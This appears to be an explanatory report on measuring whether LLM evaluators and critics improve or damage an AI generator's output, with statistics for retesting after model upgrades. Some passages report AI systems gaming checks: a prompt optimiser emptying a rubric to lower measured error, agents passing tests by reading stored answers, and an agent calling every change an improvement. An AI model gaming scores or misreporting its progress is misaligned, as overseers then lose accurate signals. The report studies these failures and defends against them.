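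The critics can make many mistakes in this role without doing much harm. When they pick a poor idea, the real test exposes it, and only one run is wasted. During training, a confident mistake teaches the proposer something false, but many other ideas can outweigh it. A wrong verdict on a finished bank transfer would have no such safeguard. Bai and colleagues counted only the real tests, but the 16 verdicts on each idea also take computing power. The arrangement saves money only if those verdicts cost less than the tests they replace. That is likely when a test takes hours of training and unlikely when it takes a few seconds.

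## Recognising when an evaluator makes the output worse

An evaluator can do harm when no later test exposes its mistakes. It can spoil correct work, push the generator towards high scores instead of good results, count useless changes as progress, or approve nearly everything. A builder can't detect these problems from the evaluator's verdicts alone, and has to compare the verdicts with something else.

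### Damage to work that was already right

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict, partway through a task, whether an agent would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per task. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the range across four versions of the intervention.

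| Tasks | Agent | Unaided | With interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need facts from several documents | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| Simulated household chores | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On the questions, all the damage came from interventions at the first or second step, in runs where the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away. Undoing a single action often made the agent drop the right answer and start searching, which set off further interventions. Better timing would have helped only a little. In one comparison, Qwen-3-8B scored 51% with the critic and 49% when it was interrupted just as often but at random. More detailed comments did not help either, and MiniMax-M2.1's score fell from 36.7%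 to 24.7% when the warning included a written explanation.

Even a critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have added just 4.0 to 7.7 points on these questions. Running the agent twice and always keeping the better result would have added 6.7 to 11.0.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the interventions. In their pilot on the household chores, the interventions corrected about 12% of Qwen-3-8B's failures and turned about 56% of its successes into failures. The break-even formula implies that such interventions help only if the pass rate is below 18%, and the agent's was about 11%. The full set of 202 tasks showed a small gain. But a 50-task pilot at that pass rate includes only about five successes per run, and some of those would have failed on a second try anyway. A second unaided run is therefore worthwhile, because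 it shows how many results change without any intervention.

An evaluator can also make the output worse because it hasn't been told the requirements. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested this on 1,080 responses to requests with requirements that software can check, such as a length limit or a keyword. The responses met 84% of the requirements at first, but only 70% after the generator revised them on the advice of a critic that saw only the response. The revisions fixed 90 failures and broke 331 requirements that the responses had met. In 185 of those 331 cases, the critic had objected to something correct, and the other 146 were side effects of edits made for other reasons.

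The generator did better with no critic. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 failures, broke 56 requirements and reached 87%. With a perfect list of the faults, it reached 90%. In a smaller test, a critic that was given the user's request but not the requirements lowered the rate by 8 points, compared with 12 for the critic that was given only the response. An evaluator in a real product could easily lack the requirements too, because the rules on format may be in standing instructions that it never receives.

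On arithmetic problems, however, the bare instruction to revise did the most harm, lowering accuracy from 88% to 69%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a generator can reread a request to check a length limit but has no further information for checking a finished sum, so it treats the instruction as a sign that the answer is wrong. Comments from a Gemini model that could see the problem lowered accuracy by 2 points, while comments from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by 5.7 points.

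Reviewing every step gives an evaluator many more chances to interfere. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a reviewer, the same model as the agent, read each step the agent proposed and either pass it or replace it. In one version, the reviewer was also given written guidance about common mistakes and useful checks. The researchers also tested the agent without a reviewer, building the same guidance into its harness as tools, instructions and automatic checks. The table shows the percentage of 100 chemistry problems that each setup solved. The task in each problem was to identify which compounds would react to form a given product.

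| Model | Alone | Review without guidance | Guidance in the harness, no review | Review with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 53 | 66 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31 | 30 | 56 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 32 | 58 | 57 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16 | 12 | 48 | 36 |

Review with guidance was slightly better than the harness version for the two strongest models and 12 points worse for the weakest, which replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed. The weakest model still did much better with guided review than alone, so the guidance was useful but the reviewer applied it badly. Review without guidance achieved very little, raising the average score of the two strongest models by 0.6 points over three kinds of task.

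A high replacement rate alone does not show that an evaluator is doing harm. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on other problems of the same kind, it replaced 88% of the steps, and 59% of the attempts succeeded. Without the reviewer, the small model solved 12% of the test problems.

The clearest sign is the number of outputs that went from right to wrong, counted separately from those that went from wrong to right because an average can hide both. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model turn pictures of tables into web code and then revise the code seven times using its own criticism. On one set of documents, the average score barely moved, although 25.7% of the tables got worse and 20.6% got better. On a set of financial tables, 41.6% got worse and 23.9% got better.

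Removing the criticism from the loop did not change the average damage to the financial tables. The model rearranged good tables simply because it was asked to improve them. Telling it to keep the existing structure unless the picture clearly showed a mistake reduced the share of financial tables with severe losses from 3.6% to 0.8%, but it did not raise the average, and Kim could not confirm that the instruction still worked once the criticism was restored. Software that compares the rows and columns before and after a revision would be a more reliable safeguard.

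Acting on fewer comments also limits the damage. In Kumar and colleagues' study, when the generator received only the most serious complaint from the critic that saw just the response, the loss shrank by about 60%. Some loss remained, which is a good reason to supply the missing requirements first.

### Optimising for the evaluator's score

When a system keeps the highest-scoring of many outputs, it favours outputs that are good and also outputs that the evaluator overrates. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out the cost for a simple case in which quality and score both follow a bell curve. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for a useless one. Quality then consists of a part that follows the score and a remainder unrelated to it. Choosing by score can't select for the remainder, which averages zero, so:

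Average quality of the chosen output = ρ × average highest score among N outputs

Both sides of the formula are measured in standard deviations above the average output. With ten outputs, the highest score averages 1.54. Choosing the highest-scoring output therefore improves quality by 1.54 standard deviations on average if the evaluator is perfect, but by only 0.77 if its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, even though its highest score still averages 1.54. The weaker evaluator would need to choose from nearly 600 outputs to match a perfect evaluator choosing from ten. In a simulation with 4,096 outputs, an evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2% of the possible gain, close to the 50% the formula predicts.

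Real evaluators don't follow the formula closely. Kim cites a 2026 study by Landesberg in which a judge with a correlation of 0.47 achieved only 21% of the possible gain. The correlation covered answers to many different prompts, but the judge had to choose among answers to the same prompt, and it often gave those equal scores. Comparing the answers in pairs raised the gain to 61% of what was possible.

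Reddy and Karmakar also had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose among short programs without running them. When it chose between two programs, its choice scored 84% as high as the better one on one set of problems and 89% as high on another. When it chose among 32, its choice scored 73% and 75% as high as the best one. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost much less. These losses occurred without any attempt to fool the judge. Ordinary samples already included some bad programs that the judge rated highly, and a model that the researchers told to write misleading code failed to earn inflated scores.

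In this simple case, more attempts always help, though by smaller and smaller amounts. But actual quality can fall if the evaluator consistently rewards some kinds of bad output. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as training against a reward model kept raising the score, quality first improved and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier seen a similar decline beyond about 400 attempts per problem.

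The same thing can happen when a system revises its instructions instead of its outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a model that rated code from 1 to 5 and a second model that rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The rating model then produced text with no ratings in it, and the software recorded a 3 for every rating. Because 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the original scores were, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric.

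Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a second case, in which an evaluator checked a system's explanations. New instructions that adopted the evaluator's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that improve themselves against a judge with no reference answers.

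An evaluator may be making the output worse if scores rise on the tasks used for tuning while results on other tasks stay flat or fall. The other tasks need a different measure, such as tests or human judgments, because the same evaluator would apply the same preferences to them. Wahi also lets simple mechanical checks overrule the evaluator. For instance, the software rejects a new set of instructions that no longer produces ratings in the required form, even if the evaluating model approves it. Wahi's account describes one engineer's experience, with between 9 and 100 cases in each test set, but checking for missing ratings takes almost no effort.

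Small test sets cause a similar problem even if the scoring is accurate, because some changes do well on them by luck. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), when changes were selected on 16 test items, the measured gain exceeded the gain on fresh items by 16.3 points in one experiment and 11.5 in another. Selecting on 256 items reduced these gaps to 1.4 and 1.5 points.

### Stagnation taken for progress

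An agent that works for days may make dozens of changes, and after the first few obvious ones it is hard to tell by reading whether the next one helps. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent a small website and asked it to increase sign-ups. Simulated visitors, which the agent could not observe, responded to features such as text length and the number of steps in the form. The agent made six changes in each run, and an evaluator decided whether to keep each one.

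The researchers compared three evaluators, with three runs each. The first accepted the agent's account of its work. The second was a stronger model that read the files, the latest change and its past verdicts, and was told to reject changes unless it saw evidence for them. The third looked up the actual number of sign-ups, which averaged 33 at the start.

| Evaluator relies on | Changes accepted, out of 6 | Accepted changes that did not help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
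|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | 6.0 | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model's reading of the work | 3.0 | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| The sign-up records | 2.7 | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The zero in the last row is true by definition, because that evaluator used the same measure that decided whether a change had helped. The agent described every change in every run as an improvement, so its descriptions were no evidence of which changes helped. The stronger model did better than chance, accepting 63% of the helpful changes and 40% of the others, but it couldn't tell from reading the page how visitors would respond.

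In one run that relied on the agent's account, the log recorded six improvements in a row, but only the first three changes raised sign-ups, from 33 to 104. In those changes, the agent removed steps from the form and rewrote the headline. It then added praise from users, an email box and a named testimonial. These additions are standard advice for such pages, but each one lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91.

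Park and Choi repeated the experiment with a task whose requirements could be checked by reading the work, such as a form with exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model made no mistakes on this task, but the evaluator that trusted the agent still accepted useless changes half the time. A careful evaluator therefore needs access to outside records only when the evidence isn't in the files.

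The exact percentages matter little because there were so few runs and the visitors were simulated. Effects would also be harder to measure on a real site, because the simulation removed chance variation and could detect the loss of a single sign-up. An evaluator that relies on outside records can also miss whatever those records don't count. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, sign-ups rose, and the evaluator that read the records approved. The stronger model had objected to a change of this kind because it would bring in unverified users, and a real business might well prefer that judgment.

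In the records of a long run, stagnation shows up as a growing list of accepted changes while an outside measure stays flat. The software should log that measure after every change and keep the best version so far to revert to. The evaluator doesn't have to show the agent the numbers. When Park and Choi's third evaluator told the agent only whether it had accepted a change, final sign-ups averaged 110, close to the 113 when it gave the full figures.

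Where no such measure exists, limiting the number of rounds at least reduces the waste. In Kumar and colleagues' test, a critic that was given the requirements added 4.8 points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third. With the critic that was given only the response, every round made the output worse.

### Approval that means very little

An evaluator that accepts almost every output rarely makes the results worse, so it is easy to overlook. Suppose two companies each use an evaluator to check 1,000 outputs, and both evaluators accept 98% of the correct ones.

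| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's pass rate | 90% | 99% |
| Error detection rate | 10% | 80% |
| Correct outputs approved | 882 | 970 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 90 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.2% |

Both evaluators approve 97% of outputs, yet company A releases 90 wrong outputs and company B releases two. Company A's evaluator raises the share of correct outputs from 90% to only 90.7%. The evaluator could also leave customers worse off. If staff used to catch 30 of the 100 errors by reading samples, but stopped because of the high approval rate, the number of errors reaching customers would rise from 70 to 90.

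Missing evidence is a common reason an evaluator makes the output worse. Kumar and colleagues describe a system that looked up passages to answer a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages didn't give the cost, though one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. An evaluator that saw only the answer found no error in three separate runs, but flagged the answer once it could read the passages.

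The same pattern held on a larger set of claims. Without the sources, three evaluators scored between 56.5% and 58.7% on the average of the true positive rate and the error detection rate, where a coin toss would score 50%. With the sources, they scored between 77.5% and 79.5%. The evaluators' prices differed by a factor of at least ten, but the best one without the sources scored 18.8 percentage points lower than the worst one with them.

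A pass rate can also depend heavily on which evaluator produced it. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a system that writes English test questions for schools and revises them until its evaluator passes them. Other evaluators agreed with that evaluator's verdicts only slightly more than chance would predict (κ of about 0.13), and agreed with one another no better. The pass rate therefore can't be used to measure how many of the questions are good, although the low agreement doesn't prove that they are bad, because κ tends to be low when nearly everything passes.

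The direct way to check an evaluator is to mix some of the generator's known failures, unmarked, in with the real outputs and count how many it rejects. Twenty failures are enough to distinguish an evaluator that detects 80% of errors from one that detects 10%, because the first will almost always reject at least ten of them and the second almost never will.

Wahi uses a related method to catch suspiciously high scores. In one of the systems, agents appeared to pass every test because they could read stored answers, but their real success rate was 68%. The test sets now include a few cases that no agent can pass without cheating, so a perfect score is a reason to investigate.

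## Testing again when the generator is replaced

All of these measurements describe one evaluator working with one generator. They go out of date when a builder switches to a newer generator, and the evaluator may then help more or less than it did before.

### What a new model changes

A better generator has a higher pass rate, which makes an evaluator less valuable on tasks the old generator already did fairly well and more valuable on tasks it almost never got right. Zhou and colleagues found that a better generator's remaining errors also tend to be harder to detect, which lowers the evaluator's value on every task.

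The table applies the formula for verifier gain to two invented tasks. The evaluator accepts 90% of correct outputs throughout. It rejects 75% of wrong outputs in the first two columns of results and only 40% in the last.

| | Old generator | New generator, errors as easy to detect | New generator, errors harder to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task (pass rate rises from 70% to 95%) | 19.4 points | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
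| Hard task (pass rate rises from 2% to 30%) | 4.8 points | 30.7 points | 9.1 points |

The upgrade removes most of the evaluator's value on the routine task but nearly doubles it on the hard task, even though the errors there have become harder to detect.

Newer models also tend to check their own work, which leaves fewer errors for a second check of the same kind to catch, but upgrading the evaluator along with the generator may recover some of the lost error detection. And people give better models harder work. Someone who used to ask for a spreadsheet formula may now ask for a whole financial model, so the generator again faces tasks it gets right only some of the time.

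The evaluator may also have been partly designed around the old generator. Its instructions may list weaknesses that the new model doesn't have, and its acceptance threshold may need resetting.

### Models that already check themselves

Lu and colleagues searched the solutions of 21 models for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". The phrases appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek families also gained almost nothing when the same model judged its finished answers, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 still gained a little.

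Lu and colleagues attribute the small gains to this earlier checking. That is plausible, but a keyword search can't distinguish a useful check from a habit of writing "wait". Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the most accurate families, so they had fewer errors to find. The explanation would at least account for a conflict with *Mind the Gap*, which found that models gained more from judging their own outputs when more computation had gone into their initial training. Those models were older and had no later training in reasoning.

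Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 allow a closer before-and-after comparison because their developer also released base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and reason through problems. That training improved accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained models rejected fewer correct answers, but they accepted more of their own wrong ones and gained less from checking themselves. The training increased the gains from judging other model families' answers, especially for Qwen3.

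The larger gain when a model judges other families is better evidence that training produced a better evaluator, because the generators stay almost the same. When a model judges itself, training changes both the generator and the evaluator, so the smaller gain could come from either. However, Lu and colleagues counted base and trained versions as separate families, so some of the trained Qwen3 models' gain came from judging the base models' weak answers. Part of the improvement may also be that the trained models understood what a judge was supposed to do.

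Evaluation can still be useful when a new model gains nothing from rechecking its own answers. The new model may be a better evaluator than the old one for a cheaper generator elsewhere in the system.

### From Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max

The study of 17 ways to check a coding agent's work included two successive generators, Qwen3.7-Max from May 2026 and Qwen3.8-Max from August. Both had the same critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, so any change in the gain should come from the generator. The table averages the gains that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report for the four designs with a separate critic and for the three that sent the agent reminders while it worked.

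| | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, separate critic | +14.9 points | +10.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench, reminders | +10.7 points | +12.4 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, separate critic | +1.2 points | +4.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, reminders | +0.4 points | 0.0 points |

On Terminal-Bench, the critic's gain fell by about a third, and the newer model, Qwen3.8-Max, did slightly better with reminders than with a critic. On SWE-bench Verified, the critic's gain rose, and reminders made no difference to the newer model's results. Only the Terminal-Bench results would fit the explanation that Qwen3.8-Max had become better at finding its own mistakes when prompted.

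Neither change is large enough to mean much. The published gains on Terminal-Bench are all multiples of 1/84 for Qwen3.7-Max and 1/75 for Qwen3.8-Max. With three runs per task, this suggests that the scores cover 28 tasks for Qwen3.7-Max and 25 for Qwen3.8-Max. If every run counts as an independent trial, chance would typically shift the difference between the two models' gains by eight or nine points on either benchmark. The observed changes were a drop of 4.5 points and a rise of about three. Comparing the models task by task could reduce that uncertainty, but the averages don't allow it.

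The results for different designs aren't independent either. All of a model's gains on a benchmark are measured against the same unaided runs, so an unlucky set of unaided runs would inflate every gain. This may have happened on Terminal-Bench, where all 17 designs improved both Qwen models by at least 3.6 points, including designs that made other models worse. Or perhaps the two Qwen models respond well to any request to check their work.

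The choice of tasks also favours the older model's critic. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues picked the Terminal-Bench tasks using the pass rates of four models, including Qwen3.7-Max, so many of the tasks are near the limit of what that model could do. A newer model may solve some of them easily. In real use, its owner would replace those with harder tasks, but the tasks in a fixed benchmark stay the same.

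So the comparison can't show whether critics became more or less useful from one model to the next. But all eight results for Qwen3.8-Max with a critic were positive, which is some evidence that three months of progress didn't make critics useless.

### What developers removed and what they kept

AI companies give mixed advice about their newest models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to delete instructions such as "use a subagent to verify" (a subagent is a second agent that the first one starts) and separate verification steps left over from harnesses for older models. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, and removing these additions saves tokens with no loss in quality.

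Anthropic's advice for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same generation, is nearly the opposite. For long tasks, it recommends telling the model to set up a way to check its work at regular intervals and to have subagents compare the work with the specification. Anthropic has published no figures to support either recommendation. Both may be right if Opus 5's users mostly set shorter tasks, where another check repeats what the model has just done. Errors have more time to build up in a run of several days.

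However, Hong and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about Opus 5, because separate copies of the model, given an hour each, found faults in two fifths of the software projects it had converted. A routine reminder to verify may well be redundant for Opus 5, even though the model still benefits from an hour of hostile testing.

The need for checking doesn't seem to fall steadily with each release. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still advises developers to ask for a final check against specific criteria, and says this reliably catches errors in code and mathematics. It names Claude Opus 5 as the only exception, though its list of current models includes the newer Opus 5.5. Anthropic also warns developers to test any advice about one model before applying it to another.

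Research from 2026 mostly supports keeping some kind of check. VeriHarness raised scores by about six points with both recent models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Rajasekaran's runs with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 fit the idea that fewer tasks need an evaluator after an upgrade, but they don't test it.

Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) found in *Vestrum* that changes to a harness can also carry over from one model to another. Their system reads the records of an agent's failures and changes the part of the harness where each error began. For one benchmark, in which an agent must work out the hidden rules of an environment, the system developed its changes using Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers tested the finished harness with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the average score rose from 47.6 to 59.8. The system changed more than the checking, so the gain doesn't measure the value of an evaluator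 alone.

Vestrum kept only checks that came early. They compared an intermediate result with recorded evidence before the agent relied on it or, for software tasks, made the agent state what had to stay true before it edited anything. Vestrum also tried evaluators that re-examined every finished answer, but dropped them because they turned more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct (9 against 5 on one benchmark, 6 against 2 on another). Those counts are weak evidence even when added together, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. Still, a retest might usefully include moving a check earlier as well as deleting it.

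### How to run the test

The retest needs a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Some should come from the set the builder used for the old generator, because they show what the evaluator now costs on work that has become easy. Others should be new and harder, because a retest that used only old tasks would understate what the evaluator can do. Anthropic similarly advises people who move to Fable 5 to start with harder tasks than they would have given an earlier model, noting that simple work tends to understate what it can do. Requests that the old generator failed and that users are likely to try again are a good source of harder tasks.

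The builder can decide whether to keep the evaluator by comparing the new generator's results with and without it. Running the old generator again might explain why the evaluator's value has changed, but the decision doesn't require it. If a newer evaluator is also available, the builder can test the new generator with that one as a third version.

All versions should run with the settings planned for real use, including how long the model thinks. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that effort levels such as "high" don't correspond to the same amount of thinking across models, and recommends testing all the levels again on a new model. If a higher effort level gives the same improvement as the evaluator for less money, the builder can use it instead of the evaluator.

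A harness usually contains several kinds of checking, which are best removed one at a time, as Rajasekaran found after cutting too much at once. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested more carefully, removing one component at a time from a harness for Qwen3.5-9B, running each version four times, and treating differences below 0.035 as noise. It also compared runs of the full harness on the two machines used and found that the choice of machine alone could shift the result by up to 0.03.

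Removing one component can disable others. In that harness, removing the ledger, a record of the work, also disabled a gate and a checkpoint that depended on it, so the test measured the loss of all three. Components can also overlap. If an instruction to self-check and a separate evaluator catch the same errors, removing either one alone makes no difference, which could lead a builder to remove both and let all those errors through. The last step should therefore be to compare the whole reduced harness with the original.

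The builder should record the gain and the added cost separately for easy, borderline and very hard tasks, since an average could hide a loss on one group. The unaided results should come from separate runs, not the ones used to sort the tasks. Some tasks land in the "very hard" group because the generator happened to do badly on them, and it will do better on those next time with or without an evaluator. If the sorting runs serve as the baseline, the builder will wrongly attribute that improvement to the evaluator.

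It also helps to choose the rule for keeping a component before seeing the results. For a set of difficult command-line tasks, Parashar and colleagues required the changed agent to pass checks that the unmodified agent failed in every run, lose no checks on other kinds of task, and cost less than 1.5 times as much per task.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose a generator succeeds 60% of the time alone and 65% of the time with an evaluator. The usual convention is to accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent runs needed for each version is then:

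Runs per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 follows from the 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a difference between 60% and 65% takes about 1,470 runs of each version, and larger differences take far fewer.

| Success rate alone | With the evaluator | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | about 1,470 |
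| 60% | 70% | about 350 |
| 60% | 80% | about 80 |

The 75 to 87 runs behind each score for the two Qwen models are therefore enough to reliably detect a difference of about 20 points, if all the runs are independent. At the Terminal-Bench prices in that study, roughly $0.40 for an unaided run and $0.47 for a run with one review, 1,470 runs of each version would cost about $1,300. For Rajasekaran's retro game maker, 1,470 runs with the evaluator would cost $294,000 at $200 each, not counting the runs without it.

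Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number considerably. Much of the variation between runs comes from the tasks, since some are easy for both versions and some are impossible for both. In a paired comparison, those tasks cancel out. Only the tasks where the two versions get different results count, either because the evaluator's version alone succeeded (a share a of all tasks) or because the unaided version alone did (a share b). The number of tasks needed is approximately:

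Tasks = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

The table shows how this works out when the difference is always five points.

| Only the version with the evaluator succeeds | Only the unaided version succeeds | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 21% | about 1,480 |
| 15% | 10% | about 790 |
| 10% | 5% | about 470 |
| 7% | 2% | about 280 |

The first row shows what two unrelated sets of runs would produce at success rates of 60% and 65%, so pairing does not reduce the number of tasks needed there. The builder needs fewer tasks when the two versions agree more often.

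If the evaluator acts only at the end, both versions can start from the same draft. The builder runs the generator once, saves and grades the result, then lets the evaluator and any revision continue from the saved copy. Any difference between the two results then comes from what happened after the draft. If revision fixes 30% of wrong outputs and breaks 3% of correct ones, as in the earlier examples, a generator with a pass rate of 60% would gain 10.2 points. Detecting that gain would take about 105 shared drafts, compared with about 340 independent runs of each version. The builder also avoids generating every output twice. Sharing a draft doesn't work for reminders or reviews that come while the agent is still working, because they change the draft itself.

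Repeating a few tasks many times does not replace testing on more tasks. Running 30 tasks 49 times each gives 1,470 runs, but they mainly measure how the evaluator performs on those 30 tasks.

Many teams will have only about 50 suitable tasks, which is too few to detect a five-point gain reliably. The result can still be clear if the evaluator fixes many more outputs than it breaks. For example, if it fixes eight and breaks one, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Fixing five and breaking three would be inconclusive, and the builder would learn more from reading those eight cases than from the percentage.
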